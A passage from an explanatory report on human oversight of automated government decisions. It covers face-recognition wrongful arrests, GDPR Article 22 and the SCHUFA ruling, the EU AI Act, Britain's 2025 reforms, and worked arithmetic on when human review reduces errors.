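People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

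For a benefits office, the first comparison bears on whether to give caseworkers the software, and the second on whether to keep caseworkers involved once the software is in use. The averages support giving caseworkers the software more clearly than they support keeping caseworkers involved. They settle neither question, because the effects varied enormously between experiments and the pooled figure mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality. An office would have to test its own staff with its own system.

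Still, people and AI did better together when they divided the work. For example, the benefits program could compare the two income figures while the caseworker phones the employer, instead of both judging the same case. People also gained more from AI when it explained its answers. Workers recruited from crowdsourcing platforms gained less than other participants, so experiments with crowdworkers may understate what trained officials would gain.

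These patterns come from comparisons between studies and could have other causes. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers by hand at each stage. Many of the peer-reviewed papers probably tested outdated models, but two almost entirely separate sets of studies have now found that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

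### Face matches that police were meant to check

Police forces often call a face match an investigative lead that officers must corroborate before making an arrest, but officers don't always treat matches that way. In a London trial of live face recognition, officers judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were, according to a study by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray that Green cites.

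In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched his photo to a still from a store's security video. He was not the thief, and his is the first known wrongful arrest in the United States caused by a faulty face match. A security contractor had also picked Williams out of a set of photos, which looked like corroboration, but she had not seen the theft and was comparing the photos with the same video.

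Even an eyewitness may add little evidence to a face match. The software searches a database for the face that most resembles the culprit's, so an innocent person it selects is likely to resemble the culprit too. A victim who then picks that person out of a lineup may only be confirming the resemblance. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face match and a lineup in which the victim chose her photo. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

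After Williams's arrest, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and called the investigation horrible. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the people who bought and deployed the system mostly responsible. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects, even though such software was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

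Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the lineup. The city also agreed to train officers in the risks of facial recognition and to audit earlier cases in which police used it to obtain arrest warrants.

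The Detroit settlement is stricter than a rule requiring an officer to review each match, because it specifies what the officer must find before acting on one. Its main weakness is that it binds only Detroit, and police elsewhere can still treat a lineup as corroboration of a match.

### The case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone or add protections to them, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a specific prediction or decision, not the broader ways a society might govern algorithms.

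His first objection is that people cannot do what the policies require. Agencies can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token reviewer. Officials who have discretion to override the software tend to override it in the wrong cases. Under the policies that require meaningful input, reviewers should be free to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Reviewers in courts and welfare offices are usually free to disagree already. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and some automation bias remains even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

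It may be unreasonable to expect agency staff to find an algorithm's mistakes. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. Finding its mistakes can also be harder than making the prediction from scratch, especially if the staff cannot see how the algorithm reached its answer.

The second objection is that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *Loomis*, the court doubted a tool's accuracy and fairness but approved it because judges kept their discretion. Green argues that the court should have kept the tool out of sentencing until those doubts were resolved. He also describes an Austrian employment service that praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion". An agency that describes its software in both ways can credit it for good results and still blame a caseworker for bad ones.

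He wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it for important decisions. They would first ask whether its purpose is acceptable, since better accuracy would not make a system that violates rights acceptable. If the purpose is acceptable, how they should use the algorithm would depend on how far they can trust it and how much discretion the decision requires.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
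|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would have to test them together before deployment, first with lay people and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring them afterward. It would also have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. Federal agencies could use their existing process for publishing draft regulations and answering public comments.

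Green reported in 2021 that no policy he surveyed required agencies to test people and software together in advance. His survey did not focus on weapons. The Pentagon's weapons directive comes fairly close to requiring such tests, since officials at the second senior review look for evidence that people can exercise judgment. OMB's memorandum for civilian agencies does not clearly require evidence that operators catch errors. A requirement for evidence like the Pentagon's might improve civilian rules without adding more sign-offs.

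### What can be said in reply

The evidence about reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions the Allegheny study only in passing, although it is unusual in using data on trained staff handling real cases with known errors. A later analysis of the Dane County trial found that the judge did better than the score alone. These results don't show that oversight works in general, but they make it hard to argue that people are bad at it everywhere. They also suggest that oversight works better when reviewers know the job and have information of their own.

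Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias but not remove it, and the West Point cadets' results are consistent with that. A rate of 8% instead of 18% would still be a large improvement for the people affected, if training was the cause.

Explanations may also be more useful than he suggests. In the pooled results for generative AI, they are associated with larger gains over people working without AI. This is consistent with the older finding that explanations increase trust in wrong answers, because if the software is right most of the time, more trust raises the average score while making the remaining errors harder to catch. Whether an agency should want explanations then depends on how bad those errors are.

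A stronger reply is that some errors arise only after a system is approved. The fault in the Allegheny tool's data first appeared in live use, so no earlier report could have described it. Monitoring might have found it eventually, but call workers were already investigating many of the families the tool had scored too low. An institution can reject a bad system, but if a good one breaks after approval, a person looking at the individual case may be the only protection.

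Democratic approval has limits too. Elected governments backed Robodebt for years, and the Dutch parliament shared the blame for the childcare scandal. A public that dislikes welfare recipients might approve a harsh program aimed at them. Green's process would at least have forced the Australian department to publish its case for income averaging, and outside lawyers might have challenged it before the first letters went out.

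Some people value a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. A person facing jail may want someone to hear her and answer for the result, even if a machine would predict her behavior slightly better. Green sympathizes, since he wants people to make decisions that need discretion, but he worries that the official who answers for the result often had no say in buying the software. A rule could hold the agency's leaders responsible as well as the reviewer.

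Much of the disagreement depends on how often reviewers in a given office catch mistakes, which an agency can measure without waiting for a fault like Allegheny's. It could add old cases in which it knows the software was wrong to a caseworker's queue, without affecting real claimants, and count how many she corrects. It should also add cases in which the software was right, because otherwise a caseworker who rejects everything would get a perfect score. If she catches few errors, the agency could give her more time or better records and test again. If that doesn't help, it has good reason to stop counting her approval as a safeguard.

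## The right to human review in European and British law

An agency may never have a reason to test whether its reviewer is careful, but European law lets the person affected by a decision challenge how it was reviewed. If a welfare office in the European Union let software cut off someone's payments without properly involving an official, that person could complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

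The right to human review comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018 to companies and most public bodies. Police and prosecutors follow a separate EU directive with a similar rule. The GDPR does not cover national security work.

### When Article 22 applies

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so an agency that makes one without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects.

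Britain kept the wording on effects when it left the EU. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples. Refusing a benefit or a visa, setting a tax bill and imposing a fine all have legal effects. Freezing someone's bank account can have a similarly significant effect, but recommending a film usually doesn't.

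"Solely" is harder to pin down. If it meant that no human took any part, an agency could escape the rule by paying a clerk to press a button. European data protection authorities closed off that reading in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The ICO draft is more detailed. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

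- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

She should do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement.

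A caseworker who approves three suspensions a minute is not meaningfully involved under this test, so the law would treat those suspensions as solely automated. The ICO also does not count the work of people who design or build a system as meaningful involvement. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, allows a commander to exercise all of her judgment before the weapon takes off.

### The exceptions

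Article 22 permits solely automated decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it and protects her interests, and when she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. The CJEU held that a law authorizing automated decisions must provide these protections too. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, face tighter limits.

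Government agencies will mostly rely on Article 22's exception for decisions authorized by law. A parliament can let a benefits agency's software decide claims alone, provided that claimants can get a human to look at the result. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose that a law might authorize. Article 22 therefore mostly requires a government with a parliamentary majority to provide human review on request, rather than to keep a human in the loop. The government must still put its plans into a law, where opponents can see them.

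### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA case, after the German company that sells banks its scores estimating how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked the company what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the banks did.

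The regulator in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that a company makes an automated decision about someone when it calculates a score that plays a "determining role" in whether that person gets credit, even if the company never sees the loan application. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

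The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation, but SCHUFA would not have to provide it and the bank could not, because it generally did not know how the score worked.

Under this ruling, SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless an exception applied. The obvious candidate was a national law that regulated the use of scores but not their calculation, and the German court seriously doubted that it qualified. The ECJ left that decision to the German court, as the law firm Heuking explains in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

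Governments use many scores like this, but it is unclear how many the ruling covers. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the score. Another court could hear different evidence. In Dane County, the judge rejected nearly half of the formula's recommendations for cash bail, so the formula did not determine her decisions the way SCHUFA's scores determined loans. The CJEU gave no percentage at which a score's influence becomes decisive, and a percentage might mislead anyway. Caseworkers who agree with a program 97% of the time may be approving its results without checking them, or checking carefully and finding that the program is usually right.

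The ruling might have helped some of the families in the Dutch benefits scandal, but only if a court had extended it. A parent would have had to show that being selected by the risk model significantly affected her even before an official decided her case. An agency that runs its own model can also explain it, so the worry about a gap in protection would be a weaker reason to extend the ruling.

The SCHUFA test requires the software to have more influence than the American "principal basis" test does, but meeting it has heavier consequences. An American agency whose program meets the "principal basis" test must follow extra procedures. Under SCHUFA, a European agency must stop making decisions this way unless it has a valid exception, and a court can overrule the agency's view of how much the score influenced a decision.

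### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. The new text would turn the prohibition into a list of situations where automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that the changes to the contract exception would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The EU's own data protection bodies were milder, saying that the changes needed clarification, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

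The change may not survive. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a new Article 22 among the position's main points. Final talks cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, so the original article still applies.

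Even the Commission's version would probably change little for public agencies, because the looser contract exception mainly helps companies. A benefits office would still need a law that authorizes its automated decisions.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for those who build and use AI. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Like the Pentagon's directive, it is mainly a rule about design. Developers must build each system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

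- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The agency using the system must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, nobody has to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. The item on automation bias is probably the weakest, since even training does not fully remove the bias.

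The Act also gives people a right that Article 22 lacks. If an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a person who believes the decision significantly harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the part the AI played. This right covers most kinds of high-risk system and applies even if an official made the final decision with care.

#### Two people for each face match

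Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the right training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Those are the main government uses of the technology, so the requirement may bind a private stadium operator more firmly than a police force.

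A second reviewer adds little if she is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 30% of lookalikes. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same lookalike only 9% of the time. But two officers comparing the same pair of photos are likely to be misled by the same resemblance, so the real figure could be close to 30%. Detroit's requirement for independent evidence addresses this problem better than adding a second reviewer does.

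#### Later dates and the military exclusion

European agencies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. Its requirements were to apply to most listed uses from August 2026, but the EU delayed them through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, adopted on June 29, 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* covers the agreement behind the delay. The requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some agencies may have longer, since the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

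The Act does not cover AI placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its user, so it also covers a private contractor that runs targeting software for an army. If a police force later used the same software to investigate burglaries, the Act would apply to that use. The preamble's two main reasons for the exclusion are that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason is much stronger for a missile than for software that a security service uses to screen job applicants for disloyalty.

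### Britain's looser rule

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 substituted four new articles for Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

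For most data, the new articles allow significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement if the organization provides four safeguards. It must inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

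The old prohibition still applies in part to sensitive data. A solely automated decision that uses health records, for example, requires either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority that justifies the decision. A department could therefore more easily automate a decision on an unemployment claim that depends only on wages than one on a disability claim that depends on a doctor's report. Organizations also can't automate significant decisions on the basis of a "recognized legitimate interest", a set of preapproved public-interest purposes that require no balancing against the person's rights.

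The reform matters less for benefits than for public bodies that had no legal authority to automate decisions. British law has let computers make social security decisions since 1998, so the benefits department could already use the exception for decisions authorized by law. The other bodies used to need a law before they could automate a decision that significantly affected someone. Now they can often rely on their general powers, without a specific vote in Parliament.

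*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act, sets parallel rules for police that cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision, without being asked, as soon as reasonably practicable. This is sensible because a suspect who does not know about a decision cannot challenge it.

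#### What counts as a decision, and as involvement

Under the new British law, the right to human review depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. With Parliament's approval, ministers can declare by regulation that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement. A government under pressure could declare a quick check sufficient, although it could also use the power to rule out rubber-stamping.

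The regulator, the ICO, takes a fairly strict view. In its draft, it tells organizations to consider how heavily a decision relies on profiling, since reviewers find complex profiles hard to question, and to record what the reviewer did. In a November 2026 report on advertising, it repeated that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*. Organizations are less strict in practice, and the regulator's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), refers to evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

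The draft may leave out some simple systems. In the ICO's view, software does not make a decision if it only applies a rule a human has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. On this reading, the law might not cover a program that suspends payments whenever two income figures differ by a fixed amount. It might not cover Robodebt either, which divided income by a formula that officials had chosen. The opposite view is also reasonable, because such systems draw a conclusion about what a particular person earned, and the draft treats automated benefit assessments based on profiling as decisions. The final guidance should settle this, because crude rules have harmed claimants as much as sophisticated models have.

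The consultation on the draft closed on May 29, 2026, but the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November. The regulator must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account where relevant. The code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

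### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

These laws assume that people benefit from human involvement. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts this in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020). He considers four possible grounds for such a right: that humans are more accurate across the population, that people should be able to take part and hear reasons, that machines do not treat people as individuals or reason properly, and that machine decisions harm society more widely. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He would usually prefer that courts enforce a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

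In statistics, a score is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as predicted. If a program gives 1,000 claimants a 20% chance of having been overpaid, about 200 of them should turn out to have been overpaid. Calibration alone is a weak test, because if 5% of all claimants were overpaid, a program that gave everyone a score of 5% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Huq uses the term more broadly, for a system whose design also addresses concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

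His proposal fits several of the failures in benefits fairly well. Income averaging would have failed almost any serious test of accuracy, and a ruling against it could have protected everyone who received a Robodebt letter, including people who never complained. The proposal would also cover biases like the one in Amsterdam's fraud model, which no claimant could have found from her own case. But a right to a good system is hard for one person to use, because she would need the agency's data, an expert to analyze it, and probably a lawyer willing to sue on behalf of many people.

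#### Dignity

One reply is that a person has a claim to human judgment even if the machine is more accurate. The legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links Article 22 to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the related argument that judgment in a democracy is legitimate partly because the person judging could one day be judged in turn, and that a machine could never be in that position.

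The argument from dignity seems persuasive for a criminal sentence or an accusation of fraud, where the state judges someone's conduct, but less so for a pension calculation. European law does not treat dignity as decisive, since a parliament can authorize automated decisions and a person can consent to them. Human review also does little to show respect for a claimant if the official approves the case in seconds without reading it.

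#### Reasons

Another reply is that people deserve reasons, which complex models often cannot provide. Huq answers that human decision-makers are opaque too. An officer can write a good explanation for a refusal that she really based on the applicant's accent. An auditor can check a program for this kind of bias by rerunning it with a different accent, but cannot rerun the officer's decision.

But the right to reasons does not depend on having a human decide. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, the CJEU held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If an agency can meet that standard, the right to reasons is a weak argument for requiring a human decision. If it can't, the right is an argument for keeping the model out of important decisions, because a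 reviewer who does not understand the model cannot explain it either.

#### Contestability

The argument from contestability seems the best of the three. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in "The Right to Contest AI" (2021), argue that American law should let people challenge significant decisions made by AI. The argument is partly about accuracy, because a challenge can bring in facts that the machine never had.

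Suppose a program refuses 2,000 applicants, 400 of them wrongly, and that officials deciding alone would have wrongly refused 600. On these invented figures, Huq is right that having humans decide every case would do harm. Now suppose that 1,000 of the refused applicants ask for review, including 300 of the 400 who were wrongly refused. A reviewer who hears their evidence corrects 240 of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 35 correct ones. Total mistakes fall from 400 to 195, fewer than either the program or the officials would make alone.

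A reviewer who sees only the program's file might fix 60 of the wrong refusals but reverse 84 of the correct ones. That would leave 424 mistakes, more than if nobody had reviewed anything. So the value of the right to human review depends mostly on what the applicant can add and whether the reviewer considers it.

How much a right to contest protects someone also depends on whether she uses it. In this example, 100 people with a good case never ask for review, and in Michigan's fraud cases the number was far larger. Without proper notice, a right to contest would have done little for those people, while a right like Huq's could have protected them even if they did nothing. A law could grant both rights.

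## What differs between domains, and the case for and against extension

A right to contest a decision helps only people who learn of the decision and can still benefit from winning. A benefits claimant who appeals can usually get her money back, but a person killed by a missile cannot appeal. Such differences heavily affect whether a person should decide before the government acts or only review the case afterward.

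### Seven uses of government AI compared

The entries below simplify a good deal, and several rest on a single well-documented case.

| Use | Can the harm be undone? | Time to decide | Number of decisions | Can the person affected appeal? | Source of the legal duty | Who answers for errors | Do errors become known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Deaths cannot | Seconds in defense, longer in a planned attack | Not public | No | Law of war, Directive 3000.09 | Commander | If someone investigates |
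| Targeting software | Deaths cannot | Minutes for a mobile launcher, days for a building | Over 1,000 targets struck in a day in Iran | No | Law of war | Commander | If someone assesses the strike |
| Terrorist threat label | Partly | Usually days or more | Secret | Rarely | NSPM-11, constitutional and privacy law | Agency head | Rarely |
| Benefits | Lost money can, eviction or illness may not | Weeks | About 867,000 possible overpayments in Australia | Yes, with proper notice | Benefits law | Agency | Often, but years later |
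| Visa | Usually, by applying again | Days to months | Large, routine caseloads | Depends on the country and visa | Immigration law, Canada's directive | Department | Wrong refusals rarely |
| Bail | Days in jail cannot | Minutes | 1,891 hearings in the Wisconsin trial | Yes | Constitution, state law | Judge | Wrongful releases only |
| Face match | Charges can, time in custody cannot | Usually days | Not systematically published | Only after arrest | Constitution, a settlement in Detroit | Police and city | If the suspect can show her innocence |

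The most important difference between domains is probably whether a mistake can be reversed, because that determines whether a later correction can replace an earlier check. An agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, so a fast appeal provides much of the protection of a prior review. But a family that loses its home while waiting for the appeal won't get it back with the repayment.

The time available varies as much within domains as between them, so it is more useful to compare what happens while the government waits. A benefits agency can keep paying a claimant while an official reviews the case, and if the claim is false, the agency loses some money. If a ship's crew waits before shooting down a missile, the ship may sink. The need for speed is therefore a good objection to human approval mainly where waiting is dangerous. It is dangerous in missile defense and when a child is reported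 to be at risk, but not in most decisions to cut off a payment or arrest a suspect.

The more decisions an agency's staff have to review, the less care they can give each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that degrades into rubber-stamping at high volume.

Whether errors become known affects reviewers as well as victims. A judge may read about a crime by someone she released, but she never learns which defendants she jailed needlessly, so she has a reason to be too strict. An officer who reviews secret threat labels may go years without learning of any mistake.

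The source of the legal duty affects who can enforce it more than what a reviewer should do. It also helps explain why human judgment matters so much in war. American civilian agencies generally must give people notice and some chance to be heard before taking their liberty or property. The law of war provides no hearing before an attack, so only a careful officer can raise the doubts that the target would have raised.

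### Who takes the blame

Formal assignments of responsibility can be misleading. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John McCain. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering without realizing it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

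The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas this person takes the blame and so protects the technology and those who chose it. The same could easily happen to a caseworker who must approve every suspension. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on liability for AI products, proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop toward those outside it.

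Fear of blame can also keep reviewers from using discretion they formally have. Many US states require doctors to consult a patient-scoring program before prescribing opioids. The vendor insists that the score does not replace a diagnosis, but Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A benefits official might similarly fear overruling software that has flagged a claimant for fraud.

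### When review removes more errors than it adds

Even a conscientious reviewer makes mistakes, and an agency can estimate whether she prevents more than she causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a program produces 500,000 outputs a year and 25,000 of them (5%) are wrong. Reviewers check every output. They catch 40% of the errors, which removes 10,000, but they also overturn 2% of the 475,000 correct outputs, which adds 9,500. The agency ends up with 24,500 errors instead of 25,000. At ten minutes per review, this takes about 83,000 hours a year, or about 46 full-time reviewers working 1,800 hours each. That is about 167 hours of review for each net error removed.

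Review reduces the number of errors only if:

**error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × wrongful-overturn rate**

In the example, reviewers overturn a wrong output in 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 of all cases and a correct one in 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so review barely helps. There are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so review helps only if reviewers are more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one, and these reviewers are 20 times as likely.

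Small changes can reverse the result:

| Arrangement | Errors removed | Errors added | Net effect | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, 5% of outputs wrong | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 fewer | 83,333 |
| Same reviewers, but only 4% of outputs wrong | 8,000 | 9,600 | 1,600 more | 83,333 |
| 5% wrong, but reviewers catch 10% and wrongly overturn 5% | 2,500 | 23,750 | 21,250 more | 83,333 |
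| Original reviewers check only the 50,000 most doubtful outputs, 20% of them wrong | 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 fewer | 8,333 |

The second row shows a problem with a permanent sign-off rule. The software has improved and the reviewers are as good as before, but their reviews now do more harm than good. In the last row, a tenth of the effort removes more than six times as many errors, but this works only if the agency can tell which outputs are doubtful. If the program assigns high confidence to wrong outputs about a group of claimants, reviewers will never see those cases.

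A catch rate of 40% may be optimistic for some offices. Under the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If 80% of errors leave a trace in the file, the reviewer spots 62.5% of those, and her correction takes effect 80% of the time, she catches 40% overall. For anyone who checked only the target database before the Minab strike, the share of errors that left a trace was probably close to zero.

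The calculation also treats errors as unrelated, but they often share a cause. Suppose 15,000 of the 25,000 errors have the same cause, as most of the reversed Michigan cases did. One reviewer who notices the pattern and gets the software fixed then does more good than everyone who corrects cases one at a time. Crootof and colleagues suggest designing systems to account for this, so that a diagnostic program, for example, might respond differently to a doctor who reports one mistake and to the head of a practice who has found a pattern. An agency that counts only corrected cases will undervalue staff who find patterns.

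### When one kind of error is irreversible

So far, every mistake has counted equally. Suppose instead that each output recommends an irreversible action, such as bombing a building, and that a wrongful action is ten times as bad as wrongly holding back. The original reviewers prevent 10,000 wrongful actions, avoiding 100,000 units of harm, and block 9,500 justified ones, causing 9,500 units. Review is then clearly worthwhile. Even the poor reviewers in the third row prevent slightly more harm than they cause, at 25,000 units against 23,750.

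Now suppose the outputs are recommendations to shoot down incoming missiles, and failing to shoot is the mistake that can't be undone. The original reviewers, with the same error rates, prevent 10,000 needless shots, which avoids 10,000 units of harm. But they also block 9,500 necessary shots, which causes 95,000 units of harm, so their review now does far more harm than good. Irreversibility therefore supports requiring human approval when the action can't be undone, and weighs against it when the delay or refusal can't be.

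A nuclear launch is the extreme case of an irreversible action. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was probably a false alarm, and he was right. When responding to a false alarm could start a nuclear war, a human check can be worth having even if it almost never catches an error, though no amount of potential harm can justify a check that never catches one.

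The arithmetic omits any value a human decision might have beyond preventing errors. Advocates of extension consider that value more important.

### Extending the standard for the sake of accountability and dignity

Supporters of extension argue that the moral reasons for requiring human judgment over weapons also apply to other government decisions. If someone should answer for a decision to kill a person, they argue, someone should also answer for a decision to jail, deport or impoverish a person. And if selecting people for death from a data profile degrades them, selecting them for a fraud investigation in the same way also degrades them, though to a lesser degree.

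Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 270 nongovernmental organizations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its paper *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* places such weapons at the severe end of a scale of harms from automated decisions. "Digital dehumanisation" is the coalition's term for reducing people to data and then using the data against them. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins with collecting personal data without informed consent and ends with autonomous weapons.

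Stop Killer Robots' *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* argues that many of the rules developed for autonomous weapons "will need to be extended (with adaptations)" to other military tools. For civilian life, it asks more generally for strong rules that stop the erosion of meaningful human control. The coalition does not propose the Pentagon's wording. The Pentagon's standard permits weapons that select their own targets, so applying it to a welfare office would not secure the human control the coalition wants.

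In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch points out that international human rights law applies in both peace and war, and so covers autonomous weapons that police might use. According to Common Dreams, the report also argues that such weapons may, in some cases, be incompatible with a principle of that law. This legal argument supports extending the rules for military weapons to police weapons. It gives less support for extending them to software that screens visa applications, where different rights are at stake and states have long restricted those rights by ordinary administrative means.

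The case for extension is most convincing for targeting software. The coalition says that strikes with only nominal human approval "do not sit far from" strikes by an autonomous weapon. If officers did approve Lavender's targets after 20 seconds each, it is hard to see why a rule on human judgment should cover autonomous weapons but not software that lists targets, since either can lead to a person being killed with little human judgment.

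The dignity argument is less convincing for the Dutch childcare scandal, where officials already made the decisions. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the strong version, the mere presence of a human makes a decision more humane. The Dutch case is good evidence against this. In the weaker version, a human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering the person's circumstances or letting them contest the result. The weaker version seems right, but it means that any rule extending the requirement to other government AI has to specify what the human does.

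Public attitudes give the stronger version some support. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, in a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But people cared far more whether the data had been gathered specifically for the decision or aggregated by a third party. An agency might therefore improve its perceived legitimacy more by ending its purchases from data brokers than by hiring human reviewers.

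### Tracking and tracing

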